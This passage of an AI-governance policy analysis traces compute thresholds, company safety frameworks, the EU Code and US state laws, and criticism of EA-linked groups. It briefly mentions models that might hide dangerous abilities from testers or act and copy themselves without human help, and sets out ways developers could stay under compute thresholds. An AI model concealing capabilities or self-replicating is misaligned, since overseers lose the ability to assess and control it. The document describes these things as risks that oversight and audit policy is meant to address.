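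The practical advantages of compute thresholds are at least as important. A developer has to budget for a large training run, so it can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting its compute normally makes the whole model worse. Finally, a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would spare most universities and small companies because of the cost of reaching it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26.

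They concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, and each quantity depended on earlier ones only through the one just before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or banks can withstand an attack.

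### A worked estimate

A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the 6 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

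Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only 38 per cent of the US threshold of 10^26. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula's result is about 6 per cent too low.

The formula counts only the parameters active for each token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses a fraction of the parameters at a time. If such a model had the same 405 billion parameters but used a tenth of them for each token, training it on the same data would take about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

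A regulator can check the compute estimate against the hardware by multiplying together the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. Llama's 16,384 H100 chips can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that the Commission can spot discrepancies. The comparison doesn't help if a developer never declares the training run.

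### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developer must report to the government | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Law presumes systemic risk, which triggers the stricter duties | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
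| Commission guidelines on the Act (2025) | 10^23 FLOP | Suggests that a model which generates text, images or video is general-purpose | In use; not binding |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, with more for large companies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
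| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois legislators passed a further bill on the most capable models, SB 315, in 2026.

President Biden's order required developers to notify the government of current or planned training above the threshold, explain how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. The order did not give officials the power to stop a model's release.

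The month after President Trump revoked the order, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known AI model had crossed 10^26. The general threshold therefore ended before any publicly known model reached it, although developers may have had to report plans for models above it. States then adopted the same figure in laws that a president cannot revoke alone.

GovAI's influence on these numbers is plausible but hard to establish. Heim and Koessler name only four papers that had suggested compute thresholds. Two date from 2023, one with Markus Anderljung of GovAI as first author and the other with Heim as co-author. RAND helped to draft the part of the order that contains the threshold. The research community had therefore published the idea early and was close to the decision, but this does not show who chose 10^26 for the order or 10^25 for the Act. Heim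 and Koessler also mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among its criteria, so the idea has appeal beyond the places where EA donors have paid for advisers.

### Where compute misleads

Algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A fixed threshold that covers every dangerous model today will miss equally dangerous ones later. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the change would probably be gradual, which gives regulators time to adjust. But it is not obvious whether regulators should lower the threshold or raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but improvements in society's defences are a reason to raise it, as are cheaper chips, which bring smaller companies within its reach.

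In response, Erben and colleagues propose using the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of danger. They suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so that it moves with the industry. This works as long as the largest runs produce the most worrying models. But it would exempt a model that was at the frontier two years earlier, even if the model had become no safer.

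Training after the main run is a harder problem. Developers now improve models with further rounds of training, often by rewarding them for correct answers. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to leave this out because it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, though they accepted that it could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. The Act's recitals, however, include it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 per cent of its compute budget for the R1 model on this stage. If the main run of such a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would exceed the EU threshold only if regulators counted the later training.

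Heim has since co-written the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting all the computation that directly adjusts a released model's parameters, with a few exceptions. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Even the broader count leaves out computation during use, including what a "reasoning" model uses to work through a problem before answering. Two models with identical training compute can therefore perform very differently if one uses more computation when answering.

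A similar gap affects companies that modify someone else's model. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes that such a company becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's threshold for a whole new model. A company could make the model much more capable with a hundredth of that amount without triggering the presumption.

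Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" model, can pass on ability without repeating most of the computation. If the teacher no longer changes, Erben and colleagues would count the compute it uses to produce the output but not the compute used to train it. A teacher with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to process a trillion tokens, or 8 per cent of the EU threshold, so a student could learn from all of those tokens and stay well under the threshold. A commentary summarised in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites distillation, efficiency gains and reinforcement learning as reasons the thresholds are becoming less useful.

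Any compute threshold will misclassify some models. The 2023 order set a much lower threshold for biological models because a small, specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train but only sharpens images, and exclude it from the general-purpose rules. Compute also does not measure how many people use a model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring that separately, since a biased model does more harm if millions rely on it.

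### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits and reply that a compute threshold should only be an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Tests of each model would then determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), also from GovAI, likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. Other laws use thresholds in a similar way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although slightly smaller platforms also pose risks. Most AI rules, such as those on discrimination in hiring or breach of copyright, do not depend on compute.

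The reply works well for models that the filter catches by mistake. Their developers have to do some tests and paperwork, and under the AI Act they can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody learns that the filter missed them unless someone examines them. The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first. Farrell and Emborg report that academics, campaigners and experts involved in the code of practice thought the relevant units of the AI Office needed almost three times as many staff.

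Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. The 2023 US order mostly required reports and set its general threshold at 10^26, while the EU's AI Act requires far more at a tenth of that figure. They still judge both laws to be largely consistent with their approach. But the EU threshold does more than filter models, because a provider above it must reduce risks and secure its model as well as report.

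### Pressure to raise the European line

Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, using a delegated act, which does not require a full new law. Erben and colleagues think the 10^25 threshold was probably meant to cover the most advanced models at the time of drafting. They estimate that training compute grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If it has continued to grow four-fold a year since the December 2023 deal, a threshold that kept pace would now be above 6 × 10^26.

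Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to lead work on the code of practice, also supported a revision. In October 2025, the study by Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year, because the existing threshold would cover more models than the regulator could examine properly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

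The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months.

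Heim's co-authors included Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, so EA-linked researchers had a documented role in advising the Commission. The European Commission (2025) credits the wider expert project with informing its guidelines on general-purpose models, which is a more definite result than FLI can show for its campaign. The researchers' advice had not changed the threshold by April 2026. If the Commission does adopt 10^26, the new threshold will match their recommendation, but France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold before the study came out.

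## Company safety frameworks and their path into codes and statutes

A compute threshold identifies the developers who must take extra care. Legislators based much of what these developers must do on frontier safety frameworks, the written policies in which developers specify safeguards for dangerous abilities in their models. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. Within three years, an EU code and the laws of three American states included versions of it.

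### From a test result to a decision

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy with five parts. The developer names the test results at which it would be unsafe to keep building more capable models, and the protections it needs to contain the danger. It explains how it will catch warning signs early and how it will respond, possibly by pausing. It also explains how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

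Biological weapons are the usual example. Anthropic (2023) ranked models by "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as one that killed thousands of people, above the risk already posed by search engines and textbooks. Other companies' language models did not count towards that baseline, because Anthropic reasoned that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

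When Anthropic trains a new model, it might begin with a simple multiple-choice test of biological knowledge and run a more thorough test only if the score is high. The testers have to get past the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1 per cent of the model's cost.

A model can also become more capable between tests. Anthropic planned to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. It aimed for the test to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If the danger began at 60 units, the test would trigger at 10. A model that stayed below the trigger at 9 units would next be tested at 36, well short of 60. This assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly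 with compute, which Anthropic admitted might not hold in the middle of training.

If the test triggered, the policy set out what would happen next:

| What Anthropic finds | What it promised to do |
|---|---|
| Level 3 security is already in place | Activate it, then continue training |
| Security is not ready | Pause training and study the result |
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to level 3 | Write a new test, update the policy, then continue |
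| The model is close to level 3 | Stay paused until the security measures are in place |
| The model has already passed level 3 | Lock down the model's parameters and consider deleting them |

These security measures only addressed whether Anthropic could safely possess the model. Before Anthropic released it, world-class experts would have to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to extract help with an attack. METR also distinguished between possessing a model and deploying it. It said a developer should not deploy a model at all, even internally, if it could not stop users from getting help with biological weapons. If the developer could not protect the model from theft, it should secure the model as well as possible and build no more like it until security improved.

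All of this depends on the tests, and METR acknowledged that the science behind them was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

### METR's part in the first policy

Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy's commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and its announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation of the framework. METR credits Christiano with much of the content and thanks Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

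Anthropic has acknowledged METR's role in drafting its safety framework. No such role has been documented for an EA-linked expert on a formal standards committee. Anthropic might have written something similar without METR, since it had already joined in the July 2023 commitments to the White House and many of its early staff had their own ties to effective altruism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published frameworks too, and METR compared the three policies to identify their shared elements.

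People close to the movement disagreed about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index page on the forum LessWrong (elifland, 2023), lists both "RSPs are pauses done right", by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", by Siméon Campos of SaferAI. Campos objected that other dangerous industries set an acceptable level of risk and then estimate whether they are below it, whereas these policies named AI abilities but left out the probabilities. In October 2023, METR edited its own page after readers worried that it seemed to present company policies as a good substitute for regulation. The edited page says that METR expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

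### From London to Seoul

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October 2023 it issued its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The first of the nine processes it lists is "responsible capability scaling". The name is close to METR's, and ARC Evals was already a partner of the government's AI taskforce, so the guidance very probably drew on METR's work. The government said in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that several companies were already using the practice. Anthropic welcomed the guidance in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy.

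That commitment changed each time a new body adopted the idea:

| Document | Wording on stopping | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic |
| British guidance, October 2023 | "Making preparations to pause development and/or deployment" | The developer, after consulting government and others |
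| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", in extreme cases | The developer, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| EU Code, July 2025 | "only proceed" if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | The developer, which must justify the limit to the EU's AI Office |

The British guidance advised developers to prepare for a pause, whereas Anthropic's policy had promised one, and the government stressed that it was not mandating any of the practices. But the guidance also included steps missing from Anthropic's policy. It advised developers to tell the authorities when a model reached a risk threshold, and again before they released it. It also advised them to give outside evaluators enough time, as well as access to versions of the model without safety training.

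At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies restored the promise to stop, but only for cases where they could not find safeguards to keep the risk below their thresholds.

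The commitments did not require companies to test for any particular ability, such as help with biological weapons. Companies could base their thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, or the setting in which people would use the model. This let them supply the probabilities that Campos wanted but made their frameworks harder to compare. The commitments were voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for publishing a weak framework or none at all.

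### The Code's Safety and Security chapter

The EU's Code of Practice was the first link between the frameworks and binding law. The nine experts who led the work on systemic risk, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, kept the frameworks' basic procedure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's abilities, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. The signatory must describe the safeguards each level requires, then test the model and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, treats the Code's "safety and security frameworks" as another name for the companies' existing policies.

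Much of the detail is new. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's first policy focused on misuse, especially for weapons and cyberattacks, and on models that could act and copy themselves without human help. It did not treat manipulating large populations as a catastrophic risk.

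If a new model may be able to help with biological weapons, its developer compares the test results with its own risk levels and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something. It also brings in qualified outside evaluators, and 20 business days is usually an appropriate period for their work. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model in the EU. The AI Office also receives the full, unredacted framework.

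The developer can avoid outside testing in two ways. If it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator, it may proceed without one as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. It is also exempt if the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This allows developers to treat the risks of 2025 as a baseline, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had refused to lower its own standard because of rival language models.

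In the chapter, Samwald and colleagues cite RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* by name as an example of guidance that developers can follow when protecting their models. This is an unusually clear trace of an organisation with EA funding. In 2023, before RAND published the report, Anthropic had consulted its authors on the company's security measures. The citation is good evidence that the report reached the drafters, but weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy's money changed the Code, since RAND has many other funders.

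Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but CSET points out that they must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot loosen them when a release date approaches. They must also use "state of the art" methods, which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice, a more demanding definition than the one in the draft European standard on risk management. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chapter's drafters acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but consider the result the best framework of its kind.

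OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission can fine any company that breaks those requirements, whether or not it signed, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

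AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a favourable commentary, predicted that the Code would make companies' practices safer. The Code has already changed METR's advice to companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies and on California's law.

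### SB 1047 and the California veto

METR's 2023 page mentions a press release in which a California state senator discussed responsible scaling. METR does not name the senator, but Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had announced plans for an AI safety bill that month. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it or help to develop it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of CAIS, so an organisation with EA funding had a publicly declared role in the bill.

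SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener had made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

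Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower bill with the same compute threshold, despite his earlier objection to regulating by size.

### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

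| Bill | Lead legislators | Normal deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Scott Wiener | 72 hours | Every year | Yes |
| SB 53, California | Scott Wiener | 15 days | None | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | 72 hours | Once | Passed by legislators in 2025, then dropped |
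| SB 315, Illinois | Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen | 72 hours | Every year | No |

In SB 53, Wiener kept the written framework but dropped the audit and the ban on release. Large developers must publish and follow their framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Before the bill passed, a group of experts that Newsom had convened recommended greater transparency. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had led the FTX Future Fund. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

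New York's legislators had passed a stricter bill that June. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law before she signed it in December. The single audit in the table comes from WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), which reports that New York required an audit when a developer became large enough to be covered by the law.

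Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which Didech and Edly-Allen modelled on the two earlier laws. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Secure AI supported the audits, but TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard for AI safety. Didech answered that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

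Legislators also made late changes to meet concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect company secrets, and they postponed the main duties by a year. The CBS News report shows that Secure AI and Anthropic took part in the final negotiations, but it does not attribute individual changes to anyone.

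Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, independent auditors must check each year whether these companies follow their own frameworks, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The companies will publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

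According to WTOP News, legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so companies may well treat the three states' laws as a national standard. But the final versions of these laws don't include SB 1047's ban on release, so a developer has to stop a release only if its own framework requires it.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

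In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with what its update page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, called "a comprehensive rewrite". Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

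Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competition as the reason for dropping the pledge, telling *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its rivals raced ahead. If the most careful developer stops, the argument goes, it loses its influence over how the others behave, and less careful developers set the pace. In place of the pledge, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also includes external review of these reports, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

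METR anticipated this difficulty in 2023, when it suggested that a policy could let a developer continue if rivals posed an unacceptable danger and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed for a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2026 policy made an exception for ordinary commercial rivalry.

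Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment causing alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since one company's pause would not stop the others. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when rivals are close and the pressure to cut corners is strongest, and the new policy withdraws the pledge in those circumstances.

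Despite the change, Anthropic must still hold back a model if it judges the systemic risks unacceptable, because it signed the Code. The Illinois audits offer less protection. The auditor will compare a company's conduct with whatever framework is in force at the time, so a company that drops a promise from its framework will no longer be audited against it.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators should work inside AI laboratories, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can examine unreleased models and training in progress, which outside testers of a finished product cannot. However, the company still decides which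 evaluators to admit and can withdraw their access.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

More scrutiny means more work for organisations that know how to do it, including some that had campaigned for it. This was already an issue with SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits. Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety products, while CAIS's lobbying arm was sponsoring the bill. Critics said he stood to profit from it. Hendrycks denied that money was his motive and gave up his shares in July 2024. That removed his own conflict, but the same problem could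 arise for anyone else in his position.

There is a good case for letting the people who designed a test run it. They know how a model might appear safe while hiding what it can do, and few others yet have the skills. If Illinois had excluded every organisation that had ever recommended audits, it would have ruled out much of the available expertise. But an organisation that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a financial reason to ask for more required tests, and a reason not to upset the clients who pay for them.

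METR has so far refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and computing credits. It relies on donors instead, and some donors to this field now hold shares in AI companies. The British guidance of 2023 recommended structuring evaluators' relationships with companies to minimise conflicts of interest, but did not specify who should pay. Under the Code, signatories choose their own evaluators, as company boards choose financial auditors. It would be safer for a regulator to collect a fee from all developers and assign the evaluators itself. Organisations like METR could then design tests, and even run them, without depending on the developer's approval for their next contract.

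Checking whether a company followed its framework is also a different job from testing a model. An accounting firm can establish whether a company ran its biological tests on time and sent the results to the right people. Judging whether those tests would have detected a dangerous model requires an understanding of both biology and AI. The Illinois law mainly requires checks that a company followed its framework, while METR and its peers are much better equipped to judge the tests themselves.

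### Whether the companies wrote their own rules

Much of this history supports the objection that companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic drafted its policy with METR's help, the British government recommended the practice five weeks later, and American states eventually required developers to have a framework and follow it. Companies could therefore influence later legal requirements through the policies they wrote. A firm that already employs a large safety team can also meet such requirements more cheaply than a smaller rival, and may welcome them for that reason.

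Before any of these laws existed, METR replied that companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly and so give regulators something that had been shown to work. It did not want legislators simply to copy the result, and it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. This reply fits events in Europe fairly well. The Code's drafters started from existing practice, then added the fixed list of risks, the safety margin and the reports to a regulator. They probably could not have written such detailed requirements in under a year if no company had tried anything similar.

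It fits the American laws less well. The states made the frameworks enforceable but left their most important content to the companies. Legislators defined the harm they wanted to prevent. WTOP News reports that Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of property damage above $1 million. (The second figure is probably an error, since the bill was modelled on California's law, which sets it at $1 billion.) But none of the three states specifies how likely such an event may be before a developer has to stop. Campos criticised the same omission in the companies' policies in 2023.

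## Criticism of the organisations' priorities

The new American laws on frontier AI mainly address disasters that kill many people or cause enormous damage. They do little for a tenant whom a landlord's software wrongly rejects, or for a warehouse worker whose employer tracks every movement. Critics believe EA-linked organisations have helped put catastrophe ahead of such harms. They object that this emphasis distracts from present problems, relies on speculation, comes from a discredited ideology and reflects the values of a small, unusual group.

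### Distraction from present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes the first charge in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It accepts that long-term risks matter and that research on them could in theory complement work on present harms, but argues that longtermist arithmetic prevents this in practice. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The policy's expected value is ten million lives, more than that of a programme certain to save a million people today. With a large enough future population, it would exceed that of any programme that helps only people alive now. A right not to suffer discrimination hardly enters the calculation, because nobody can express it as a number of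 lives.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against other threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but concede that showing how common or serious the bias is would take empirical research.

The arithmetic describes strict longtermism fairly, but it is less accurate about how the main funder behaves. Coefficient Giving still pays for work on global health, which would make little sense if extinction outranked everything else. The case for AI safety also does not depend on longtermism. Loi and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, but Moskovitz and Tuna might otherwise have spent that money on malaria nets rather than on algorithmic discrimination. Their other example, the fellow in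 Senator Heinrich's office, is better, because an office with one technology fellow gets that person's sense of what is urgent and would need a second fellow to get another.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist. These effects then draw attention from present harms. (Uuk works for FLI, so the analysis comes partly from one of the organisations under criticism.)

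Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any step of the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the surge in AI investment, and note that executives dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy without warning of extinction. Policymakers have also continued to address present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might spend its time removing biased material from its training data, which would do little to prevent a takeover by AI.

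These examples show that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm. They are weaker evidence about how much more politicians would have done about discrimination if nobody had warned about extinction, because time spent on one bill can't be spent on another.

Kayser-Bril (2026), also writing for AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the distraction is deliberate. He contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about future catastrophe so that present harms look small and only they seem able to control the technology. His evidence of motive is thin, because he relies on the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which FLI published and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. His evidence about timing is stronger.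 American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, yet by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction. The subject had clearly reached the official agenda, but this does not show that policymakers had stopped addressing discrimination.

### Experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

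The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

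| Study | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate risks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales; neither significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Slight rises in capability, likelihood and impact; none significant after correction |

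The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point out of five in the first and third studies. But participants in the third study still thought immediate harms more likely. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and which did not recur in the larger third study.

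This is good evidence against the idea that extinction stories make people worry less about other risks, but it doesn't show what happens in a legislature. Participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a committee with ten days of hearings has to divide them between extinction, surveillance and other risks, just as a research council has to divide a fixed budget. Reading five headlines is also very different from receiving years of grants, fellowships and briefings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction, treating the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaving open the effects on funding and regulatory attention.

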